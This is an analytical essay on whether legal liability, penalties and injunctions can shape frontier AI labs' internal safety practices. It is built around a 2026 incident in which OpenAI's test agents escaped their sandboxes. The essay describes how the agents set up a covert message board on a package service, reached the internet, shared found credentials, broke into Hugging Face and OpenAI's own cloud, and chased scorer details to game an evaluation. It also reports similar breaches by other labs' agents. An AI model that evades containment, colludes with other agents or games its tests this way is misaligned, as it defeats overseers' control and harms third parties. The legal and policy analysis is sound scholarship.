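# Legal liability and enforcement as a lever on frontier AI labs' internal safety practices

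## The labs, their safety practices and the case for legal pressure

Frontier labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As with any other company, people they injure can sue, regulators can seek fines, and courts can order them to change how they work. Since the summer of 2026, lawyers, state officials and researchers have argued over whether these legal risks change what the labs do internally, before a model reaches any customer. They disagree about how a lab contains a model under test, who watches the model, whom the lab tells when something goes wrong, and when the lab stops.

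### What labs do before release

Much of this work now involves AI agents, which use software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. Labs usually test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what code the agent can run and whether it can affect anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for example, describes cloud sandboxes with no internet access for certain tasks. The tests, which labs call evaluations, measure what a model can do. One, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which the model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag," as proof.

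Monitoring means noticing when an agent strays. Many current models write out their reasoning while they work (their "chain of thought"), and a lab can run a second system over that text to catch trouble early. OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into this after the events of July 2026. Incident reporting covers what a lab tells victims, officials and the public. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, recounts how Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs that summer and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. A lab can also pause, as OpenAI did when it delayed its largest training runs after the July attack.

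Few rules dictate these choices. Gabriel Weil observes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that most existing and proposed AI regulation applies only once a company releases a model to outsiders. Until then, the developer's own policies mostly govern. The Hugging Face attack took place entirely before release.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs an online repository where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. Problems with OpenAI's agents had begun two months earlier. During May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, it did not allow agents to access the internet or contact one another, but they could reach an internal service for downloading software packages. On May 12, one agent left a note there asking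 other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By May 26, an agent had used a weakness in the same service to get onto the open internet.

OpenAI says an internal team observed both the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' traffic took the package service down completely. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. Staff had therefore come across the board at least twice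 before the attack, but OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

On July 8 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the aim was to measure the most the models could do. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them rebuilt the message board that evening and again found a way to the internet. Two days later one of them shared Hugging Face login credentials it had found exposed on the public web. The main intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In the days up to July 19, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network,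 where they obtained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected the intrusion first and stopped it. The company disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking on its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert inside OpenAI on July 19 prompted an investigation, staff linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on July 20, and the company announced on July 21 that it was responsible.

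Accounts of who discovered OpenAI's role differ somewhat. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with finding the activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August. He concluded that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By either account, about a week passed before anyone at OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

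Two reports appeared on August 26. The longer one, at 91 pages, came from METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. They concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in its July statement that the models were looking for test solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task, but in their reasoning text they kept returning to the scorer, which they expected to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's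 version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI conceded in its own 37-page report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing and exploiting the systems around them, which may have taught them to do this. A set of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

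Neither document settles whether OpenAI took adequate care, the question a court would care about most. On that question, the public has OpenAI's own account and the allegations of those now suing it. Greenblatt (2026), in a post that summarizes the joint investigation and shares its title, writes that the agreement with OpenAI left out questions including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that they marked any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000.

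Other labs had similar episodes. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic disclosed its Claude models had breached three companies since April, and that Meta disclosed one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, which Meta blamed on a contractor's misconfiguration. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* counts four cases for Anthropic. It also reports that Google admitted Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May, and that OpenAI admitted its agents broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

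### Who can take a lab to court, and for what

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff in July. Its head, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that Hugging Face would not go to court for now (AFP, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). Slabe considers this decision rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. The decision also shows a limit of private lawsuits, which happen only if someone with a claim chooses to sue.

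Most private claims of this kind would be torts, civil wrongs for which the injured party can recover damages. The most common tort is negligence, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, and courts apply it to a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Weil points out that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable no matter how well it had hired and trained that person. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so he thinks vicarious liability does not currently apply to what it does.

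A regulator or a state attorney general acts for the public, so neither needs a victim who is willing to sue. Either can seek a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state for breaking a law, separate from any compensation. A state can also sue to stop a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. California did both when it sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. It is seeking $2,500 for each violation and a court order requiring the company to install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

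An injunction is a court order that tells the defendant to do something or to stop. Private plaintiffs can ask for one, as the law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did in a September suit against OpenAI. Damages and penalties make a company pay for bad outcomes or broken rules, but leave it to work out how to avoid paying. An injunction can require a specific safety practice, and a judge can punish a company that ignores it.

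Only public prosecutors can bring criminal charges. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil cases, and for serious offenses they must normally also prove a guilty state of mind. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, and he doubts that a prosecution over the July attack would succeed. Unlike damages, a conviction publicly condemns the conduct, Slabe notes, and allows a court to place the company on probation and order it to build a compliance program under supervision.

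### The argument for binding penalties

People who want more legal pressure on the labs start from different places, but their case comes down to something like this:

1. Outsiders bear much of the harm when a lab's safety practices fail.
2. Competition punishes a lab that is more cautious than its rivals.
3. A lab can withdraw a promise that it made voluntarily.
4. So only binding legal action, with real penalties, will change what labs do internally.

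The claim about outsiders draws on an old idea in economics, that a business takes too many risks when others bear the losses. Hugging Face had to investigate and clean up after an experiment it had not agreed to. The California Attorney General argues that governments, businesses and internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. It is hard to tell how far this applies to the July incident, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, and Slabe acknowledges that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately.

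An analysis in Lawfare describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down together. A lab that moves computing power and capital from capabilities to safety may fall behind one that does not. The article quotes Elon Musk of xAI, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until recent years because he did not want to make the Terminator real.

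Advocates could also draw on the events of summer 2026 for their point about voluntary promises. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood, set the dates and the questions, and has no obligation to do so again. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI statutes arguably did not even require anyone to report the attack. He says that left a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit. California goes further, alleging in a lawsuit that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. OpenAI disputes the case.

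Slabe comes closest to endorsing the conclusion in full. He thinks society cannot keep relying on the labs to police themselves, and he proposes a new crime of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, with a defense for companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions. Weil wants courts or legislatures to impose strict liability, because OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless and failed anyway, and because the defendant holds the evidence that could prove fault. Porcaro (2026) states a similar view in the title of *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Tyler Whitmer, who founded LASST, places his hopes in the injunction. He told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that it would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop models.

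Others favor liability without going so far. Ryan Clarkson argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can supply much of the pressure needed. His firm has brought several suits against AI companies, so he has an obvious stake. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard the technology as socially useful, but he expects negligence law to push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

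Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, is among those who reject the argument. He objects to holding the developers of a general-purpose technology responsible for how it is used. He reasons that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so the law should regulate the finished product. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes him at length but calls the comparison "a bit absurd." Ng's analogy concerns misuse by customers, so it is less relevant to the July attack, which involved no customer.

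OpenAI calls LASST's case meritless, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to California's suit by pointing to the company's "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. He also complained that the state had singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If he is right about that effort, a lab can investigate and fix its practices before a court orders it to.

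Legal pressure might also make labs less candid, a worry that people outside the companies share. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outside investigators after the next serious incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They were writing about publicity, but developers have more to lose from a lawsuit. One reason Weil gives for why the practical obstacles to suing OpenAI are so low is that the company's own blog post described the decision to weaken its models' safeguards.

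## How the threat of paying changes what a company spends on safety

Liability affects safety spending by changing what an accident costs the company. In the standard economic model, which Steven Shavell sets out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a firm spends an amount x on care. An accident that does harm H to outsiders then happens with probability p(x). More care makes the accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, x*, is the one that minimizes

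x + p(x)·H

At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. The model assumes that the firm knows the odds and considers only its expected costs, which are strong assumptions to make about a frontier lab.

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that a lab's agents escape during testing and do $2 billion of harm to outsiders, for an expected harm of $200 million. A $50 million containment upgrade would cut the chance to 4% and the expected harm to $80 million. Counting only one year of benefits, the upgrade would save society $120 million in expected harm. Whether the lab buys it depends on how much of that harm the lab expects to pay for.

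With no liability, the company declines the upgrade, because it costs $50 million and saves the company nothing. In Shavell's model, customers can discourage carelessness without court action if they are the ones at risk and can see how dangerous each seller is, because a careless seller loses their business. Victims who aren't customers have no business to withdraw. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying the models that broke into it.

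American lawyers often express negligence's standard of reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended in New York harbor. On Hand's test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only lowers the risk, P is the amount by which it does so. The upgrade costs $50 million, and six percentage points of $2 billion is $120 million, so a lab without it is negligent. The lab can therefore pay $50 million and owe nothing even if its agents escape, or skip the upgrade and face $200 million in expected damages. It buys the upgrade and stops there, since further spending would not reduce what it owes.

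Under strict liability, the lab pays for the harm however careful it was. Its expected costs are $200 million without the upgrade and $130 million with it ($50 million for the upgrade and $80 million in damages), so it again buys the upgrade. Strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care if courts set the negligence standard at x*.

That condition is hard to meet. A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also establish what the lab did and what it should have done, which means estimating how much each precaution would have reduced the risk. If the lab knows the court's standard is too low, it will do only what that standard requires. If it cannot predict what the court will decide, it may overspend as a precaution.

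### How much risky activity takes place

A lab also chooses how many dangerous tests to run, and the two rules affect this kind of choice differently, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In one of his examples, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence if he hits a pedestrian, so he may drive on a whim and ignore the small risk that each extra mile brings. Under strict liability he would have to pay for every accident, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the harm he could expect to cause. Careful taxi operators also owe nothing under negligence, so their fares leave out the cost of accidents and people take too many rides.

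Suppose the invented lab's testing program is worth $100 million a year to it before safety costs. Under negligence, the lab buys the upgrade for $50 million, owes nothing further and keeps the program. Under strict liability, the program costs the lab $130 million, so the lab cuts back or stops. If nobody else benefits from the program, stopping is the right result, because the program costs society $30 million a year more than it is worth.

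A court hearing a negligence claim over the July attack would examine how well OpenAI contained its agents, but probably not whether it needed to test tens of thousands of them. Shavell suggests that courts leave the amount of activity out of the negligence standard because they would struggle to work out how much is worthwhile. They have the same trouble with precautions they cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, and much of a lab's internal safety work is of this kind. A court can find out whether the lab installed a monitoring system, but it will find it harder to judge how attentively staff read the alerts. Strict liability gives the lab a reason to get these things right even if no court reviews them.

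Courts can make up for some of this by requiring more care than x*. Shavell shows that a stricter standard makes the activity more expensive, so people do less of it.

The advantage of strict liability is less clear when victims can also reduce the risk. Exposed login credentials helped OpenAI's agents in July, so outsiders' security matters too. Courts can discourage carelessness by refusing damages to victims who did not take reasonable care. But a victim who does take care, and expects full compensation, has no reason to limit its exposure. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care can lead both to choose the right levels of care and activity. He would choose strict liability where restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. That condition seems to hold for a lab testing hacking agents, since websites can't reasonably be expected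 to stay offline.

### When the company escapes paying

So far we have assumed that the lab pays for all the harm the law assigns to it. In practice, victims may not know who harmed them, be unable to prove it, or decide not to sue. If the lab expects to pay for only a share q of the harm, its expected damages under strict liability are q·p(x)·H, and its incentive to take care falls in proportion.

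With q at 25%, the upgrade saves the lab $30 million in expected damages but costs $50 million, so the lab declines it, even though it is as valuable to society as before. A court can restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by 1/q. The lab would then owe $8 billion for $2 billion of harm in the one case out of four where it has to pay. On average, it would bear the full cost of the harm, so it would buy the upgrade.

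| Rule | Expected cost without the upgrade | Expected cost with the upgrade | Does the lab buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 million | No |
| Negligence, lab always pays when at fault | $200 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, lab always pays | $200 million | $130 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, lab pays one time in four | $50 million | $70 million | No |
| Strict liability, lab pays fourfold damages one time in four | $200 million | $130 million | Yes |

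Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when enforcement is weak, because a lab that buys the upgrade escapes liability altogether. If a court charges a negligent lab for the whole harm, the lab buys the upgrade when q is above 25%. Under strict liability, q has to be above about 42%.

Jeremy Bentham described the multiplier in the early nineteenth century, and Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime made it a standard idea in economics. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains it with the same one-in-four chance and fourfold penalty. The article notes that some judges now accept the multiplier as a possible reason for punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) would ordinarily allow them only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a company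 always pays for the harm it does, charging it more makes it spend too much on care and give up activities that are worth their risks.

The chance that a frontier lab escapes liability is hard to estimate, but it is certainly not zero. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and Anthropic initially missed three intrusions by its own models. A victim could also be unable to prove who was responsible if several labs had agents loose at the same time. Courts traditionally require the victim to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so if three labs were equally likely culprits, none would pay. Liability also doesn't cover some harms. No court would make Meta pay, for example, in a scenario Weil (2024) imagines in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*: Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and get closer to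 the frontier, and OpenAI then hurries and releases something harmful.

American law provides only part of the multiplier. Weil points out that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in cases of AI harm, and that courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victim's losses. A lab that was merely careless would therefore usually pay ordinary damages, as in the fourth row of the table. State penalties can add to that amount, but at the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking from OpenAI, a state would have to prove 2.4 million violations to collect the extra $6 billion in this example.

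A company can also influence q. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage labs from investigating and disclosing new risks, which he finds especially worrying because society relies on the labs to discover them. Suppose an internal inquiry would produce documents that raise the invented lab's q from 25% to 50%. The upgrade would then save the lab $60 million in expected damages, so the lab would buy it. But the lab's total expected costs would rise from $50 million to $90 million, so a lab that cared only about money would rather not hold the inquiry.

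A fixed multiplier would make this worse, because a lab that disclosed an accident would pay four times the harm it had done. Shavell himself would impose punitive damages on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one that causes harm in a noticeable way. By the same reasoning, a lab would owe ordinary damages if it promptly told a victim what its agents had done, and more if it hid what they had done.

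### Paying for a risk and taking it anyway

After the upgrade, the lab still has a 4% chance each year of doing $2 billion of harm. Suppose it could remove that risk for the coming year by delaying a release to do more testing, which would cost it $200 million in lost business. The delay would save at most $80 million in expected damages, so the lab releases on schedule, even under strict liability with every victim compensated in full. If it makes the same choice every year for a decade, the chance of at least one $2 billion accident is about one in three.

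Full liability makes the lab pay for any harm it causes but still lets it take the risk. In the model this is an advantage, because preventing the harm would cost more than the harm itself. The delay would be worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeded $5 billion. Making the lab wait regardless would require something that can forbid the release, such as a regulation or an injunction.

The calculation also treats the lab's cost of delay as society's cost, which is doubtful when labs are racing one another. If $150 million of the lost business goes to a rival that is no more dangerous, society loses only $50 million from the delay and avoids $80 million in expected harm. Society would then benefit from the delay, but the lab would still decline because its own cost is $200 million. On the other hand, users who have to wait for a useful model bear a loss that does not appear in the lab's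 accounts. Which effect is bigger varies by case, and a court awarding damages for an accident would not normally consider either.

### Lawsuits after the harm or rules before it

Regulation works earlier than liability because an agency can require a precaution, or forbid an activity without it, before anyone gets hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

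Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. Weil thinks this is true of AI. He expects an agency to make some rules too strict and others too lax, and to be especially bad at getting companies to look for new safety methods. He thinks strict liability would reward that search, whereas negligence would only require well-established practices.

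The labs surely know their systems better than any agency does, but what staff know may not reach the people in charge, as OpenAI says happened with its agents' message board. A lab can also underestimate its risks. If the invented lab believed its risks were a tenth of their true size, it would expect the upgrade to save $12 million instead of $120 million, and it would decline the upgrade even under full strict liability. To address this, Weil proposes requiring insurance, which would bring in an insurer that makes its own, probably more cautious, estimate.

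Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar problem with taxes on the harms of AI. Developers disagree about how risky their systems are, and a regulator cannot observe their beliefs, so a tax does not lead all of them to the right decision. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released to the public immediately or needs controlled testing, and then approve or withdraw it based on the test results. This might work well for released products, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so the regulator would also need rules for the tests.

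For the largest harms, a lab's limited ability to pay favors regulation over liability, because liability gives the lab little reason to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

How likely victims are to sue depends on the kind of harm. When harm is spread thinly over many people or appears years later, few victims sue, and regulation works better than liability. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than damage from carbon emissions because they will be more concentrated and come from identifiable systems. Break-ins at named companies fit this description fairly well, although it was OpenAI that traced the July attack to its agents. Hugging Face's decision not to sue shows that victims may not bring a suit even when the harm has been traced. State attorneys general can act in some of the cases where victims don't sue, without a new regulatory scheme.

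A liability system has an advantage in running costs when accidents are rare, because nobody goes to court until something happens, while inspectors must be paid every year. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so an agency would have few places to inspect, and a trial about whether a lab contained its agents properly would need expensive experts on both sides. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that neither tool reduces risk enough alone, because regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay, and that it is generally better to use both.

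That conclusion fits frontier labs well, and the disagreement over AI is mostly about which tool should come first. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung called tort law important but subsidiary, and said they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. In his reply, Weil put liability at the center and proposed other measures to fill its gaps. For instance, a lab might be unable to defend itself against hackers working for a foreign government, however much it stood to lose, so he thinks some regulation and direct government help with security may be justified.

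### The risk of deterring too much

Making a company pay for all the harm it does gives it the right incentives only if it also receives all the benefits. AI developers do not, since a model that helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis may be worth far more to the patient than the developer earns from it. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for general-purpose models, because general-purpose technologies tend to have many benefits that their makers do not capture.

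He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may make the model refuse far more often than is good for users as a whole. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if its decision to provide the information was unjustified. He also thinks liability has probably driven some very beneficial products, including vaccines, off the market.

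An old reply, from an English judgment of 1880 that Ramakrishnan quotes, is that a dangerous machine whose profit does not cover the damage it causes "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." This works only if the profit measures the machine's whole value. The modern reply is that governments should pay separately for the benefits to outsiders. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, recommends combining strict liability with such subsidies. Weil agrees, and regards letting AI developers avoid paying for the harm they cause as a badly targeted subsidy. He adds that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, the threat of liability will mostly lead them to do that.

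Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. A developer with generous public funding would still lose money each time its model gave a helpful answer that someone later misused, so it would still have the model refuse. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change this, and he doubts that a legislature will enact one or that officials could run it well.

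His examples, though, concern what models do for users, while the containment upgrade is an internal safety measure that takes nothing away from them. It prevents $120 million in expected harm at a cost of $50 million whether the outside benefits of the lab's work are large or small, so uncaptured benefits are no reason to excuse a lab that leaves it out.

The objection is stronger against strict liability when the question is whether to run the tests at all. If the invented lab's program, worth $100 million to the lab, also brought outsiders $50 million in benefits, such as better defenses against hackers, it would be worth $150 million to society against costs of $130 million. Under strict liability the lab would still drop the program unless someone paid it for at least $30 million of those benefits. Under negligence it would keep the program and buy the upgrade. But it would also keep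 the program without the outside benefits, when society would be better off if the program were dropped.

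## Negligence and product liability claims against an AI developer

Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. To win, a plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the harm was foreseeable, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. Courts often treat foreseeability as part of duty or causation.

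Ramakrishnan first analyzed how these rules apply to AI in 2024, with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They warned that developers who take too few precautions face a significant legal risk, and that nobody could be sure how courts would apply existing doctrines. Courts have since issued several rulings in cases about chatbots that allegedly harmed their users. None appears to have decided whether a lab was negligent because an agent escaped during a test, so any prediction about a claim over the Hugging Face attack is partly guesswork.

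### The steps of a negligence claim

Duty is rarely in dispute when the harm is physical. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care, and this applies to a lab that tests a model as much as to one that sells it. The duty can even extend to crimes by outsiders. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case in which the court recognized that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people.

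Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly financial, such as staff time spent on investigation and cleanup. Courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, partly because one accident can cost a huge number of people money. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near Los Angeles recover income they lost after a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, because they claimed no injury or property damage.

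Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses did, because OpenAI's agents ran code on its servers and it could call that property damage. Courts disagree, though, about whether interference with software and data counts. If the attack had taken Hugging Face offline, a customer that lost sales would probably recover nothing.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional torts. A developer would have a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as breaking into a company's servers. He wrote the rule for agents that a developer releases. The reasoning seems to apply equally well to an agent that escapes, but a judge would still have to accept it.

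The parties would mostly dispute breach, which requires the plaintiff to show what a reasonable lab would have done differently. The plaintiff would start with the warnings OpenAI's staff had from late May onward and their decisions to continue testing. OpenAI's argument that its leaders didn't know about the message board is of limited help, because courts normally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

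OpenAI could answer that it closed the route it knew about before the tests resumed, and that the tests required weaker safeguards. A jury would then need a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct. In a malpractice case, other doctors can testify about what a competent doctor does. But no settled practice exists for containing a hacking agent or for training one safely, and most of the people who could testify about it work for the labs. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP in an interview carried by The Straits Times that the standard is "all a bit unwritten" because no AI agent had done this before.

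The defendant also holds most of the evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many labs disclose so little about their safety measures, testing and governance that liability is hard to establish when harm occurs. They propose that labs keep much fuller safety documentation, modeled on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a lawsuit has begun, but first has to describe a breach convincingly enough for the judge to let the case proceed. The July attack is unusual because OpenAI and the outside investigators published well over 100 pages about it. Without such reports, the victim of an attack might have only its own server logs.

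Courts already have a partial solution, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Ramakrishnan would apply the same idea to AI. A plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, could take the case to a jury with no other proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

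This would help Hugging Face a great deal, but the comparison with the barrel is imperfect because people know how to keep a barrel in a warehouse. If even a careful lab cannot yet reliably contain its agents, an escape is weaker evidence of carelessness. That difficulty is part of Weil's case for strict liability.

### Why the next incident is easier to foresee

Foreseeability requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. According to AFP, OpenAI had not anticipated that its models would leave their test environment. That position is hard for the company to maintain, because agents had already reached the internet in May. OpenAI could still argue that going online is very different from breaking into another company, but the two seem fairly close for agents whose task was to practice breaking into software.

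Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor, told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if it were sued, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving a lab could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen." Each disclosure adds to the evidence of foreseeability. If a lab reads how OpenAI's agents misused a package service and leaves its own service open in the same way, it will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

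Past incidents also affect what counts as reasonable care. The hypothetical lab in the earlier example can buy a containment upgrade for $50 million. If it reasonably believed that the upgrade would reduce the chance of $2 billion in harm by only one percentage point, the expected benefit would be $20 million, and the lab could skip the upgrade without being negligent under Hand's test. If incidents at other labs then show that the reduction is six percentage points, the expected benefit is $120 million, and a lab without the upgrade is negligent under the same test.

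The effect is limited to similar incidents, so the July attack is poor evidence that an agent would manipulate a financial market, for example. A lab's own near misses count against it if the plaintiff finds them in the company's documents, even if nobody outside had heard of them. A lab that keeps an incident secret therefore mainly protects its rivals, who can go on saying that they had no warning, though they are also less able to prevent the next incident.

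### What caused the harm

OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the attack, which other victims might be unable to prove in their own cases. Hugging Face would still have to show that the precaution OpenAI failed to take would have prevented the harm. OpenAI could argue that closing the agents' first route to the internet in May might have made no difference, because they found a way out again three days after it closed that route on July 5. A plaintiff probably has a stronger argument that better monitoring would have prevented the harm, because three days passed between the agents' escape and the main intrusion.

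Courts are often lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan recounts a 1962 case in which a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. A search could easily have failed, but the court made the shipowner pay full damages. In a later case, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Not all courts go this far, but in those that do, a plaintiff with good evidence that OpenAI should have stopped the tests would not need to prove exactly what stopping them would have achieved.

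The Indian Express reports that a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, bars companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. A company can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility. For example, if Hugging Face was careless with the login credentials that the agents found, a court could reduce the damages it receives in proportion to its fault.

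### Safety frameworks as evidence

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test models for and what they will do if they find them. California and New York now require the largest developers to have one. These frameworks could fill part of the gap in the standard of care.

American courts generally let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they don't treat breaking a rule as negligence by itself. The rule can show that the company knew about a danger and thought the precaution was practical. If a lab's framework promised that staff would halt any test in which an agent reached the internet, and staff let one continue, the lab would have difficulty arguing that halting it would have been too expensive. California makes a similar allegation in its suit against OpenAI, but no court has ruled on it yet.

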